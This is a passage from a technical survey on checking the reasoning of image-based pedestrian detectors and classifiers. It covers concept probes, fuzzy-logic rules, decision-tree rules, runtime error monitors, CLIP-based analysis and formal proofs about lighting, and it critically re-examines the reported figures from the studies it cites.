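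The TCAV score is the share of images of a class for which S is positive. If S is positive for 170 of 200 pedestrian images, the score is 0.85. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues rule out meaningless directions by retraining the probe, typically 500 times, against different random images. They accept a concept only if a t-test shows that the average score differs significantly from 0.5, the value they would expect if the concept had no consistent effect.

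Tests with TCAV on two widely used image classifiers showed that red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. A husky often accompanies a dogsled but is not part of one, so TCAV can reveal reliance on context as well as on the object's own features. In a further experiment on images where the importance of each concept was roughly known, the TCAV scores closely matched that importance.

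The score counts only the sign of S, so a concept that raises the person score by a tiny amount in every image gets the maximum of 1. The score also describes only the effect of very small changes. TCAV can test whether painted crossings influence the person score, but only if someone thinks to test for them.

### Locating body parts inside a detector

A street scene may contain several people, so a probe that detects a leg without locating it is of little use for checking a detector. Schwalbe (2021), in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, adapted an existing method called Net2Vec to locate body parts. In a convolutional network, a layer's activations form a coarse grid over the image, with a list of numbers at each position. The method applies the same linear probe at every position to produce a rough map of where the activations indicate a leg,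 then enlarges the map to the size of the image.

Schwalbe scored the maps by their IoU with the true positions, pooled over the test images. The original Net2Vec had an average IoU below 0.05 for body parts, and a probe could reach that by marking every pixel. Changing the training procedure made the maps much better. Schwalbe trained probes for legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes on two image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG16, and on Mask R-CNN, a two-stage detector. The probes worked best on the detector and worst for hands and feet in the two classifiers.

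The directions of the probes were also related in a sensible way. "Hand" was close to "arm", "foot" was close to "leg", and "eye" differed most from the rest. If a network's direction for "foot" were closer to "eye" than to "leg", engineers would have a reason to examine either the network or the probe.

Schwalbe then tested whether the probes still worked as people appeared larger or smaller. A detector might represent the legs of a nearby pedestrian differently from those of a distant one, and a probe trained mostly on one size would then miss the other. Schwalbe estimated each person's full height in the image from the visible joints, assuming a real height of 1.7 metres, and sorted people into four groups. The closest group had too few examples, so the test used the other three:

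| Group | Estimated height relative to the image |
|---|---|
| Far | 0.20 to 0.38 |
| Middle | 0.38 to 0.71 |
| Close | 0.71 to 1.33 |

The probes trained on all sizes scored lower on smaller people, but the drop was no larger than Schwalbe expected from the IoU measure, which penalises errors on small objects more heavily. Schwalbe concluded that the networks represent body parts in mostly the same way at all three sizes.

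The test left out very small people. The smallest person in the "far" group is 80 pixels tall in an image 400 pixels high, whereas a pedestrian at the edge of a car's detection range may be much smaller. The result therefore supports a claim only about people at short and medium distances. Engineers would have to repeat the test on smaller figures before extending it to the distances at which a fast car must start braking.

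### Scoring logical rules about parts

Once probes can locate body parts, engineers can check whether the detector's boxes agree with those locations. *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic* (Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid, 2022) tests the rule that heads and limbs belong to a person. It uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, with a truth value between 0 and 1.

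The method evaluates the rule at every pixel. The truth value of "this pixel belongs to a person" is the confidence score of the detected box that covers the pixel, or 0 if no box does. The probes supply the truth values for the body parts. The detector stays unchanged.

For the rule "if a head is present, a person is detected", let h be the truth value of "head" and d that of "person detected". The Łukasiewicz implication, one of the versions that Schwalbe and colleagues compared, gives the truth of the whole rule as:

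min(1, 1 − h + d)

If the probe's output is 0.9 for a head and the detector's output is only 0.3 for a person, the rule has a truth value of 1 − 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.4 and an alarm value of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The next table compares this fuzzy rule with a yes-or-no rule that treats every value of at least 0.5 as true.

| Head | Person detected | Truth of the fuzzy rule | Truth of the yes-or-no rule |
|---|---|---|---|
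| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1 |

The yes-or-no rule counts the near-agreement in the second row as a complete violation, whereas the fuzzy rule counts it as a very slight one. Both rules are fully satisfied when neither the probe nor the detector registers a pedestrian, as in the last row, so they can't reveal a person whom the network has missed altogether.

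Schwalbe and colleagues applied the method to Mask R-CNN and to EfficientDet D1, a detector about a third of its size, with probes for eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles. They used the method to find unusual failures, compare detectors and raise alarms during operation.

To find unusual failures, the researchers looked through the images with the lowest rule scores. Mask R-CNN drew boxes that were too small around people whose visible parts were separated by an obstacle, and it seemed to confuse features of people with those of animals and puppets. EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden. Developers can respond to such findings by, for instance, adding training images of people standing behind lamp posts.

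To compare the detectors, the researchers averaged the rule's truth value over all pixels and images. With one version of the logic, Mask R-CNN scored 0.991 and EfficientDet 0.975. Both scores are close to 1 because most pixels show no body part and so satisfy the rule automatically. The distance from 1 is more informative, and it is nearly three times as large for EfficientDet.

For alarms, they looked for images in which the detector had missed a substantial part of a person. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty image has a higher alarm value than a randomly chosen sound one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC was between 0.62 and 0.63 for Mask R-CNN and between 0.67 and 0.70 for EfficientDet, so the alarm values separated faulty images from sound ones only weakly.

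Some of the monitors' high scores could be matched by raising an alarm on every image. Every version of the Mask R-CNN monitor reached 0.975 at its best threshold on F10, a measure that weights recall far more heavily than precision. But Schwalbe and colleagues counted 27.7% of the test images as faulty, and at that rate a constant alarm would also score 0.975. For EfficientDet, they report a recall of at least 0.98 with a precision of at least 0.60. All versions of that monitor had an F10 of 0.993, which a constant alarm would match if a little under 60% of EfficientDet's images were faulty, so this monitor may also be barely better than a constant alarm.

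The monitor was more useful with a stricter threshold. For EfficientDet, it caught about one faulty image in ten, and at least 95% of its alarms were correct. That detection rate is too low to protect a pedestrian, but the monitor would help developers who want a short list of real failures to study.

The researchers also tried the reverse rule, that a detected person should have a body part, to catch the detector's false alarms. By their definition, only 1.6% of Mask R-CNN's boxes and 0.03% of EfficientDet's were false alarms. With errors so rare, even a monitor that ranks boxes well produces mostly unnecessary warnings. The monitor's best F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, was about 0.25 for Mask R-CNN and 0.12 for EfficientDet.

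The quality of the probes limits all these results. At the best threshold, the IoU of the Mask R-CNN probes was 0.44 for eyes but only 0.18 for wrists. A broken rule can therefore mean that the detector missed a person or that the probe detected a wrist where there was none.

### Decision rules from neuron activations

Feature-guided analysis replaces the weighted sum of a linear probe with a short list of conditions on individual neurons. Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, describe the method and replicate it on new data. Engineers label a set of images according to whether each shows a feature, such as a pedestrian, and record the activations. They then fit a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the images by whether one neuron's activation lies above or below a limit. Any branch that ends in images of only one kind becomes a rule,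 for example:

if neuron 15 ≤ 0.68 and neuron 9 ≤ 0.34, the feature is present

A rule's precision is the share of images meeting its conditions that show the feature. Its recall is the share of images showing the feature that meet the conditions. The researchers who introduced the method tested it on TaxiNet, a network that tracks the centre line of an airport runway, and on YOLOv4-Tiny, a small detector for road scenes. Formica and colleagues could not repeat those experiments because the TaxiNet data belongs to Boeing and the retrained YOLOv4-Tiny was never released. They wrote their own version of the program and tested it on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, and on microscope images of three types of lymphoma. The table gives averages over the rules for all features in each dataset, measured on test images.

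| Dataset | Precision | Recall | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet (original study) | 76.7% | 61.9% | 3.5 |
| YOLOv4-Tiny (original study) | 74.3% | 32.1% | 18.1 |
| Handwritten digits (replication) | 99.6% | 60.3% | 23.4 |
| Lymphoma images (replication) | 99.4% | 46.1% | 14.0 |

The replication's high precision is weak evidence about road scenes. The features it used were the network's own classes or groups of them, such as "digit 1" or "1, 4 or 7". The rule for "digit 1" begins with a condition on what appears to be the network's output for that digit, just before the final conversion to a probability, so the rule mostly restates the network's classification. For the lymphoma images, Formica and colleagues had no true labels for the individual small patches, so they kept only patches that the network classified with a score above 95% and used its classifications as labels.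 The rules therefore matched the network's classifications, whether or not those were correct.

On the road scenes, the rule for "pedestrian present" had 25 conditions. It selected 35% of the images with a pedestrian (recall), and 70% of the images it selected had one (precision). The rule for "vehicle present" did better, with 91% precision and 59% recall.

How much a rule covers also depends on the network. Across three networks trained on the handwritten digits, average recall ranged from 60% to 82%, while precision stayed above 99%. Retraining one design on different portions of the lymphoma images gave average recall of between 67% and 90%. Engineers who retrain a detector would therefore have to extract and test the rules again.

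*Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (Formica, Zanenga and colleagues, 2026) joins several rules for the same feature with "or" to raise recall. Each image follows only one branch of a decision tree, so rules from one tree never overlap and their recalls add up. In an example from the paper, one rule correctly covers 2,900 of the 4,000 images that show a feature and wrongly covers 31 others. Another correctly covers the remaining 1,100 and wrongly covers 221. Their recalls of 72.5% and 27.5% add up to 100%. The combined precision is 4,000 ÷ 4,252, or about 94%, compared with 98.9% for the first rule alone.

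Joining the ten rules with the highest recall raised test recall by 25.8 percentage points on the handwritten digits and 30.8 on the lymphoma images. Precision fell by less than one point on each. Before joining, precision was above 99% on both datasets, so there were few errors to add up. Single rules on the road scenes were wrong about a quarter of the time, so joining ten of them could produce many more errors.

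Engineers can also extract rules that predict mistakes. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes such rules for TaxiNet, and a system could use them as a runtime monitor. Of 5,554 test inputs, 755 met one rule's conditions, and the network's output was unacceptable for all of them. The rule came from the same test inputs, so its precision on new images may be lower.

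### Monitors that compare a detection with its parts

Two systems from 2023 check for body parts during operation without reading the detector's activations. *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors* (Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) uses a separate small network to check each box the detector reports. The network is a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts and then chooses a class from those predictions alone. Its concepts are head, arm, torso, leg and hand for people, and wheel, window, headlight, door and licence plate for cars. If the detector reports a person and the small network finds a car, the system raises an alarm.

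Before looking for parts, the monitor converts the contents of the box into an image of edges that changes little with illumination. The conversion lowered accuracy on clean images of people by about two percentage points but raised it greatly in poor conditions. In artificial fog, the network classified 84.7% of people correctly, compared with 34.6% for a version without the conversion. In artificial snow, the figures were 65.4% and 35.3%.

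The next table shows how well the monitor caught false detections. Precision is the share of alarms that pointed to a real error, and recall is the share of the detector's false boxes that triggered an alarm.

| Detector and test images | Object | Monitor retrained on the detector's errors | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, everyday photographs | Person | No | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| YOLOv5, everyday photographs | Car | No | 0.44 | 0.12 |
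| SqueezeDet, road scenes | Pedestrian | No | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| SqueezeDet, road scenes | Pedestrian | Yes | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| SqueezeDet, road scenes | Car | No | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| SqueezeDet, road scenes | Car | Yes | 0.81 | 0.56 |

Without retraining, the monitor missed almost all of the false boxes. Many of these were badly placed boxes on real people, and a box around half a pedestrian can be an error or can correctly mark someone standing behind a car. The researchers inspected more than 50 supposed hallucinations that the monitor had let through, and most were real objects that the annotators had missed or labelled inconsistently. Retraining raised recall sharply, but Keser and colleagues don't report what share of the boxes were false, so it is unclear how far the monitor's precision of 0.72 exceeds what flagging every box would achieve.

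The monitor examines only boxes the detector has already reported, so it can't find a missed pedestrian. Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Errors in Person Detection*, address that gap with a detector for eight body parts, including the head, torso and hands. If the part detector finds a hand outside every person box, their monitor warns that the system has missed someone. If a person box contains no detected part, the monitor warns that the box may be false.

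They compared three designs. The first, the baseline, checked the main person detector against a second person detector. The second checked it against a separate body-part detector. The third used one network trained to find both people and body parts, and compared the two kinds of detection. The table shows how well each design flagged images with at least one missed person, for three types of detector on 11,691 everyday photographs. Each cell gives recall, then precision.

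| Type of detector | Second person detector | Separate part detector | One network for people and parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 0.10 / 0.87 | 0.44 / 0.77 | 0.52 / 0.85 |
| YOLOX | 0.20 / 0.85 | 0.40 / 0.85 | 0.45 / 0.84 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 0.03 / 0.87 | 0.42 / 0.79 | 0.52 / 0.81 |

With Cascade R-CNN, the main detector missed at least one person in 3,903 images. The second person detector led to correct warnings for 132 of these images. The part detector led to correct warnings for 1,651, but also to 440 false warnings. A second detector trained for the same task apparently tends to miss the same people, whereas the part detector can still find a hand or a foot when most of the body is hidden.

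Schwaiger and colleagues say they reduced missed people by a factor of up to nine, but that factor compares net gains, meaning the number of missed people the monitor found minus the number of body parts it reported where there was no person. Even the best design gave no warning for almost half the images with a missed person. They also trained and tested only with people whose bounding boxes covered at least 2,247 pixels, roughly 30 by 75, so the figures don't cover distant pedestrians.

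The monitors caught few false person boxes, with a recall of at most 0.21 for the separate part detector and 0.06 for the joint network. Training one network on people and parts together prevented more of these errors than the monitors would have caught, reducing the number of images with false boxes by up to half.

### When the network doesn't use a readable concept

None of this shows that a detector finds people by their heads and limbs. Detector B from the day-and-night example responds to upright shapes on the stripes of a crossing. If its activations also happened to contain information about heads, a probe would find that information at every size, a decision tree could turn it into rules, and every pedestrian on a crossing would satisfy the rule "if a head is present, a person is detected".

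Detector B would break the same rule away from the crossing, where the probe would still detect a head but the detector would not detect a person. If the probe is right, a clear violation means that the network had information about a head and did not turn it into a detection. Agreement between the probe and the detector is much weaker evidence, because the two results may come from separate cues. Engineers should therefore evaluate such rules on scenes that break the usual link between people and their surroundings.

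A runtime monitor benefits from information in the detector's activations that the detector does not use. A monitor that detects human heads from these activations can correct the detector only when the detector has failed to act on that information. The monitor's value depends on how many errors it catches, regardless of which features the detector uses.

*Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance* (Schwalbe, 2022) describes another way to study a network's reasons, which is to train a simple, readable model on the probes' outputs to imitate the network's answers. Schwalbe reports that such models can imitate the network closely, so the concepts are enough to predict its answers, but the network may reach them in a different way.

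To show that a detector uses a concept, engineers need to intervene on its activations. TCAV is a mild intervention, since it considers only an infinitesimal step. If the detector accepts either a head or a pair of legs, TCAV can miss a cue, as a gradient map can, and erasing one of the two concepts may have no effect because the other is enough. Engineers therefore also need to erase concepts in combination, as Canizales and colleagues do.

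A simple way to erase a concept is to subtract the part of the activations that lies along its direction:

a′ = a − (a · v)v

If the activations a are (3, 4) and the head direction v is (0.8, 0.6), then a · v is 4.8. Subtracting 4.8 × (0.8, 0.6) from the activations leaves (−0.84, 1.12), which has no component in the head direction. Engineers then run the remaining layers on the new activations and check whether the network still detects the person.

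Erasing "head" might also remove the detection only because it gives the remaining layers an unfamiliar value. Many layers never produce negative numbers, so the layers after them would not have received a value like the −0.84 in this example during training. A grey patch on a photograph can disturb a network in the same way. One control is to subtract an equally large amount along random directions. If that removes as many detections as erasing "head" does, the result is not evidence that the detections depended on heads.

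Engineers can also compare erasing a concept from the activations with editing the photograph. If covering a pedestrian's head lowers the detector's confidence but erasing "head" from the activations does not, the detector probably uses the head in a form that the probe has not captured. If both lower confidence by a similar amount, and erasing random directions or covering other parts of the body does not, engineers have good evidence that the detector relies on the head to find that pedestrian.

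## Using a vision-language model to check a vision network's reasons

A vision-language model (VLM) is trained on images and text to score how well a description fits an image, so engineers can look for a concept by typing its name. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) uses the VLM CLIP to examine a separate image classifier. It maps the classifier's embeddings into CLIP's embedding space and tests rules such as "if the network predicts truck, the image matches 'wheels' better than 'wings'".

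### Translating one network's embeddings into another's

CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. Its training moved the embedding of each image towards the embedding of its caption, so the two can be compared directly. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which depends only on the directions of two embeddings a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of a. The result is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. CLIP can also classify images. Engineers embed a caption such as "an image of a truck" for each class and choose the class whose caption is most similar to the image.

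The classifier under test has an embedding of its own, and its numbers mean something different from CLIP's. Mangal and colleagues connected the two with an affine map:

z = Mw + d

In this formula, w is the classifier's embedding of an image and z is an estimate of CLIP's embedding of the same image. M is a 512-by-512 matrix of weights, and d is a list of 512 constants. The researchers ran the training images through both encoders and adjusted M and d to minimise the average squared distance between z and CLIP's actual embedding.

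They represented each concept by putting its name into dozens of captions, such as "a photo containing a metallic object", and averaging the text embeddings. Averaging evens out the slight differences between embeddings of different wordings.

Suppose both embeddings have only two numbers and the fitted map is z₁ = w₁ + 1 and z₂ = 2w₂. If the classifier's embedding of a truck photograph is (3, 1.5), the map turns it into (4, 3), which has length 5. Let the direction for "wheels" be (1, 0) and the direction for "wings" be (0, 1). The cosine similarity is then 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 for "wheels" and 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 for "wings", so "wheels" scores higher than "wings", as it should for a truck.

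### From a concept rule to a linear program

Checking photographs one at a time can't prove that the rule always holds. Mangal and colleagues therefore had a solver search a whole region of embeddings for a counterexample, meaning an embedding that the network classifies as a truck although wings outrank wheels. It looks for numbers that satisfy four conditions:

1. Each number in w lies between a lower and an upper limit: lᵢ ≤ wᵢ ≤ uᵢ.
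2. The truck score is at least as high as the score of every other class.
3. The map gives the translated embedding: z = Mw + d.
4. Wings outrank wheels by at least ε: z · q(wings) ≥ ε + z · q(wheels), where each q is a concept direction scaled to length 1.

The solver maximises ε. If the maximum isn't positive, the rule holds throughout the region. A positive maximum measures how badly the network can break the rule there.

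All four conditions are linear, meaning that they only multiply the unknowns by fixed numbers and add the results. The comparison of cosine similarities is linear because both divide by the length of z, which cancels out. The scores in the second condition are linear because the head of this classifier is a single layer of weighted sums. The problem is therefore a linear program, which standard software solves quickly, and checking each rule took no more than a few seconds. A head with several layers would need a more powerful solver.

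The region is harder to choose. Two training images of trucks might have embeddings (2, 1) and (4, 2). The map turns these into (3, 2) and (5, 4), so wheels score higher than wings in both. The smallest box containing the two embeddings spans w₁ from 2 to 4 and w₂ from 1 to 2, so it also contains (2, 2). That point maps to (3, 4), where wings score higher than wheels. If the head classifies (2, 2) as a truck, the rule fails in this box, even though both photographs satisfy it and perhaps no photograph has that embedding.

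A smaller box, with w₁ from 3 to 4 and w₂ from 1 to 1.5, contains no counterexample. But wheels outrank wings everywhere in that box, so no prediction by the head could produce one, and we learn nothing about the head from the proof. A proof would be more informative for a region where wings sometimes outrank wheels, because it would show that the network never classifies an embedding there as a truck when wings rank higher.

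### What the solver could prove

The case study used RIVAL10, a set of 26,000 photographs in ten classes, which people had labelled for 18 attributes such as "wheels", "hairy" and "wet". The network under test, ResNet18 (a smaller version of ResNet-50), classified 96.73% of the test images correctly. CLIP, used as a classifier, reached 98.79%.

Mangal and colleagues counted an attribute as relevant to a class if annotators had marked it on more than 70% of that class's training images. Trucks had six relevant attributes (wheels, tall, long, rectangular, metallic and text) and twelve irrelevant ones. Pairing each relevant attribute with each irrelevant one gave 72 rules for trucks and 522 across all ten classes. They tried to prove only the rules that held on more than 95% of the training images.

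They tried boxes of decreasing size. The largest covered the embeddings of all images the network classified as trucks, and a tighter one left out the misclassified images. They then sorted the truck images into 11 groups with similar patterns of neuron activity and drew a box around each group. The violations became smaller as the boxes shrank. Only two of the 11 boxes had no violation of any rule, and each of those contained a single image, so a proof about either box adds nothing to a test on its image.

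Other boxes satisfied some rules and broke others. The network came closest to guaranteeing that "rectangular" outranks "patterned", but it could break the rule that "wheels" outranks "colored-eyes" much more severely. Mangal and colleagues suspect that many violations come from meaningless embeddings inside the boxes rather than from faults in the network. Nobody knows how to mathematically describe the set of embeddings that real photographs produce.

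They also tried to prove such rules about CLIP itself, using boxes centred on the average embedding of each class. The solver found a counterexample every time, even when the box extended only a quarter of a standard deviation on either side of the average.

The solver analysed only the head and the map, although the paper presents its results as a demonstration that proofs are possible for very large models. The solver did not examine how the encoder turns pixels into an embedding, so a new photograph of a truck may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. Proofs about changes to the image itself have to include the encoder, which makes them much harder.

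### How the map can hide a shortcut

The reliability of such a proof depends on how well CLIP represents the concept and how accurate the map is. To check the first, Mangal and colleagues measured how often each rule held on CLIP's own embeddings of the test images. For trucks, the rates were consistently high except for rules about "text", although most of the truck photographs contain text. A network that failed those rules might therefore still be detecting the text correctly.

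On the test images, the map had an R² of 0.786, so it reproduced about 79% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings. CLIP correctly classified one photograph as a plane, while ResNet18 classified it as a ship. When the researchers translated ResNet18's embedding of the photograph and gave it to CLIP's classification head, the result was also "ship". The translation preserved ResNet18's mistake, which is useful for diagnosis, but the example also shows that a translated embedding can differ enough from CLIP's own to change the classification.

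The map can also mislabel a shortcut as a meaningful feature. Suppose a classifier recognises trucks only by the asphalt beneath them. In the training photographs, asphalt usually appears with trucks, and CLIP's embeddings of those photographs point towards "wheels". A map fitted to these photographs would learn to translate the asphalt signal into "wheels". The rule that wheels outrank wings could then hold for every predicted truck, even though the classifier never used wheels to recognise one.

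RIVAL10's annotators also outlined each attribute, so engineers could erase the wheels from a truck photograph and check directly whether the translated embedding moved away from "wheels". They could also test photographs of empty roads. If "wheels" scored high on those, the map would have learned the association between roads and trucks.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer et al., 2025) presents a tool that places individual components of a network in CLIP's embedding space, instead of translating the embedding of a whole image. According to Fraunhofer HHI, a German research institute, engineers can use the tool to find components tied to spurious correlations and the training images responsible for them.

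### Telling encoder errors from head errors

In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) used the same ResNet18, dataset and CLIP model to locate the source of errors. When ResNet18 misclassified an image that CLIP classified correctly, they translated ResNet18's embedding and gave it to CLIP's classification head. If the answer was still wrong, the embedding had apparently lost the information needed, so they attributed the error to ResNet18's encoder. If the answer was right, the embedding was apparently sound, so they attributed the error to ResNet18's head.

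ResNet18 misclassified 163 test images, and CLIP classified 145 of them correctly. Hu and colleagues attributed 61 (42%) of these 145 errors to ResNet18's encoder and 84 (58%) to its head. For example, ResNet18 classified one photograph of a ship as a dog, but CLIP's head classified the translated embedding as a ship, so they counted a head error.

They checked the method by randomising some of the network's weights, so that they knew where the fault was:

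| Where they randomised weights | Attributed to encoder | Attributed to head |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 61 | 84 |
| Throughout the encoder | 4,271 | 405 |
| In the head | 101 | 4,571 |
| In one block of encoder layers | 1,183 | 3,064 |

The method worked for faults spread through the encoder and for faults in the head. When the fault was in a single encoder block, the method wrongly attributed 72% of the errors to the head. Its estimate that the head caused 58% of ordinary errors may therefore be too high.

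Semantic heatmaps show which concepts an error affects. A heatmap is a grid with the 18 concepts along both sides, and each cell gives the share of a group of images in which one concept outranks another. Subtracting the heatmap of misclassified trucks from that of correctly classified ones shows which comparisons changed. For encoder errors, several comparisons involving "wheels" or "text" differed by 0.25 to 0.45, so Hu and colleagues suggested that the network handles those concepts badly. But only eight truck images had encoder errors, so a single image can shift a cell by 0.125.

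Adversarial examples gave a clearer result. Hu and colleagues changed each test image's colour values by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, and ResNet18 misclassified every altered image. They attributed 93% of these errors to the encoder. This fits how the attack works, because the head receives only the embedding, so altered pixels can affect its answer only through the embedding.

### Flagging errors during operation

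Hu and colleagues also turned the heatmaps into a runtime monitor. For each class, they made one heatmap from correctly classified images and another from faulty ones. When a new image arrives, the monitor works out which concepts outrank which and raises an alarm if the pattern is closer to the heatmap from faulty images. The table gives the monitor's overall results on images not used to make the heatmaps. The names in brackets are standard attack methods.

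| Faulty images | Faulty images flagged | Sound images not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Small change to every pixel (PGD) | 67.8% | 79.2% |
| Small change to every pixel (FAB) | 68.3% | 95.0% |
| Small change to every pixel (FGSM) | 74.0% | 94.3% |
| Small total change (PGD) | 9.7% | 91.7% |
| Ordinary misclassifications | 16.3% | 95.1% |

Hu and colleagues summarise this as roughly 80% detection accuracy for both attacks and misclassifications. For the first three attacks, the two columns average between 74% and 84%, so the summary is fair. The fourth attack rarely fooled ResNet18, and the monitor barely distinguished its images from unaltered ones.

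The 80% is misleading for ordinary misclassifications, because the monitor caught only 16.3% of them according to the overall row. That total is inconsistent with the rates for individual classes, which run from 50% to 100%, since an overall rate can't be lower than every class's rate. The class rates are also unreliable because the test included only about 40 misclassified images, or about four per class. Some of these rates also came with many false alarms. The monitor flagged 92% of the correctly classified images of horses and similar animals.

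ResNet18 misclassifies about 33 images in 1,000. At the overall rates, the monitor would flag 5 of those and 47 correctly classified images. At the average of the class rates, it would flag 24 of the misclassified images and about 270 of the correctly classified ones. Either way, about nine in ten alarms would be false.

A simpler monitor would run CLIP on every image and raise an alarm whenever its classification differed from ResNet18's. On the test set, ResNet18 made 163 errors and CLIP made about 60, with 18 images that both got wrong. This monitor would therefore catch at least 145 of ResNet18's errors and raise only about 42 false alarms. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP could serve as a monitor but consider it too slow to run during operation. Their own monitor needs only the map and the stored heatmaps.

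### NASA's SemaLens proposal

In November 2025, Mavridou and colleagues, at NASA's Ames Research Center, proposed combining these techniques in a toolset called SemaLens. They describe their paper as a research idea, and most of the toolset is still a plan:

| Part of SemaLens | Purpose | What the researchers have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Check image sequences against a written requirement | One example with a rover |
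| Test | Measure which conditions a set of images covers | A definition, without results |
| Image generation | Create varied test images from a requirement | A plan that builds on earlier work |
| Analyse, explain and debug | Examine a network through the embedding map | The RIVAL10 case studies |

In the monitor example, a rover on a designated path must keep moving until it reaches a traffic cone. A companion tool uses a language model to turn that sentence into a formula about events over time, which software converts into an automaton, a simple machine that changes state as each image arrives. The automaton's inputs are whether the rover is on the path and whether it has encountered the cone. CLIP compares each image with a caption for each condition, and the monitor treats the condition as true if the similarity exceeds 0.4. The monitor marked the requirement as met from the third image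 onwards.

One short sequence can't show how often the monitor is wrong. Engineers would have to set the threshold for each caption by testing it on labelled images, because a similarity of 0.4 isn't a probability of 40%. The requirement also has no deadline, so until the cone appears, the monitor can't distinguish a slow rover from one that will never arrive. Because CLIP scores the camera images directly, the monitor doesn't show which features the rover's own detector used to find the cone.

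The proposed coverage measure uses the same kind of threshold. An image covers a feature such as "fog" if its similarity to a caption for that feature is high enough, so engineers could look for gaps in a large set of images without labelling them. If only 50 of 10,000 images passed the threshold for "fog", they could collect more foggy images. But if CLIP responded only to dense fog, the measure might miss hundreds of images with thin fog. It could also count overcast scenes without fog.

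### How reliable the judge is

CLIP can fail in the same conditions that engineers want to test a detector in. Hu and colleagues found that their version of CLIP was only 14.8% accurate when they changed the brightness of the images. A check that depends on this model could therefore report missing concepts at night when the detector is working well. Hu and colleagues limit their method to images that CLIP classifies correctly, so few images might be left to check in poor light.

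Road scenes often contain several objects, but CLIP produces one embedding for the whole image, so a high similarity to "wheels" doesn't show whether the wheels belong to a truck or to a bicycle beside it. Researchers have so far tested the method on single-object photographs in ten classes, none of them pedestrians. To explain a detector's output, the method would need a separate embedding for each bounding box.

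VLMs that answer in words can describe positions, but not reliably. Mavridou and colleagues acknowledge that VLMs still struggle with complex spatial relationships, but consider *Monitoring Safety Properties for Autonomous Driving Systems with Vision-Language Models* (Toledo, Elbaum and colleagues, 2025) promising. *RSLiveBench-UAV* (2026), a benchmark of spatial understanding in drone images, reports overall scores between 0.11 and 11.92 for five VLMs specialised in aerial images or robotics. The best of them scored 54.58 on one task and zero on several others.

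*BetterCheck*, a study of VLMs for car perception, warns that they can overlook pedestrians and describe road users who are not there. Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, found that VLMs could recognise corrupted images but acknowledged the corruption only when asked about it directly. An engineer who asks such a model whether a pedestrian's head is visible should therefore ask separately whether the image is clear enough to tell.

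Recent driving research mostly uses vision-language models (VLMs) for other purposes. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a VLM receives the camera image with the planned path drawn on it and estimates whether the car will collide. The researchers calibrate the estimate because the model may be overconfident. *Vision and Language* (2026) concludes from three driving systems that VLMs are most useful for expressing risks, intentions and limits on behaviour. Neither approach tests which features a separate detector relies on.

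A monitor can also use embeddings from large vision models without named concepts. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, estimated how common each embedding was among familiar images and flagged the rare ones. This found unusual driving images better than existing methods did, and it also identified images likely to cause errors in other networks. The method can flag an unfamiliar scene, but an engineer would still have to find out whether the unfamiliar part was the pedestrian, the weather or the road.

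## Mathematical proofs about lighting, viewpoint and closed-loop behaviour

Testing a detector shows how it responds to the images in the test set, while a proof covers every input in a defined set, including images that nobody has taken. For example, engineers could test whether a detector finds a pedestrian at twenty brightness levels, or prove that it finds the pedestrian at every level between the darkest and the brightest. The proof applies only to the set they have defined, and describing a realistic set mathematically can be harder than completing the proof.

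### Separate pixels and a shared change in brightness

Suppose a very simple detector computes its score from two pixels, a and b, and reports a pedestrian if the score is at least 0.3:

score = 0.8a − 0.5b + 0.1

In one photograph a is 0.6 and b is 0.4, so the score is 0.38. If each pixel may vary separately by 0.1, the score is lowest when a is as dark as possible and b as bright as possible, and highest in the opposite case:

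0.8 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.25

0.8 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.51

The lower limit is below 0.3, so engineers can't prove that the detector always finds the pedestrian. A change in overall brightness, however, shifts both pixels by the same amount t:

score = 0.8(0.6 + t) − 0.5(0.4 + t) + 0.1 = 0.38 + 0.3t

With t between −0.1 and 0.1, the score stays between 0.35 and 0.41, and the proof succeeds. The wider range included pictures in which one pixel darkens while the other brightens, which a uniform change in brightness can't produce. In real lighting, overexposed pixels stop at their maximum value, and a street lamp brightens one side of a pedestrian more than the other, so a realistic set of pictures needs more variables than t.

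### Passing bounds through the layers

A real network has many layers, and verification software has to carry the bounds through all of them. Interval bound propagation calculates each neuron's lowest and highest possible values from the ranges of the neurons before it. Where a weight is negative, the highest input gives the lowest result, as with pixel b. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), a study of networks for data transmission, describes this method as the fastest but loosest, with bounds that often become useless in deep networks.

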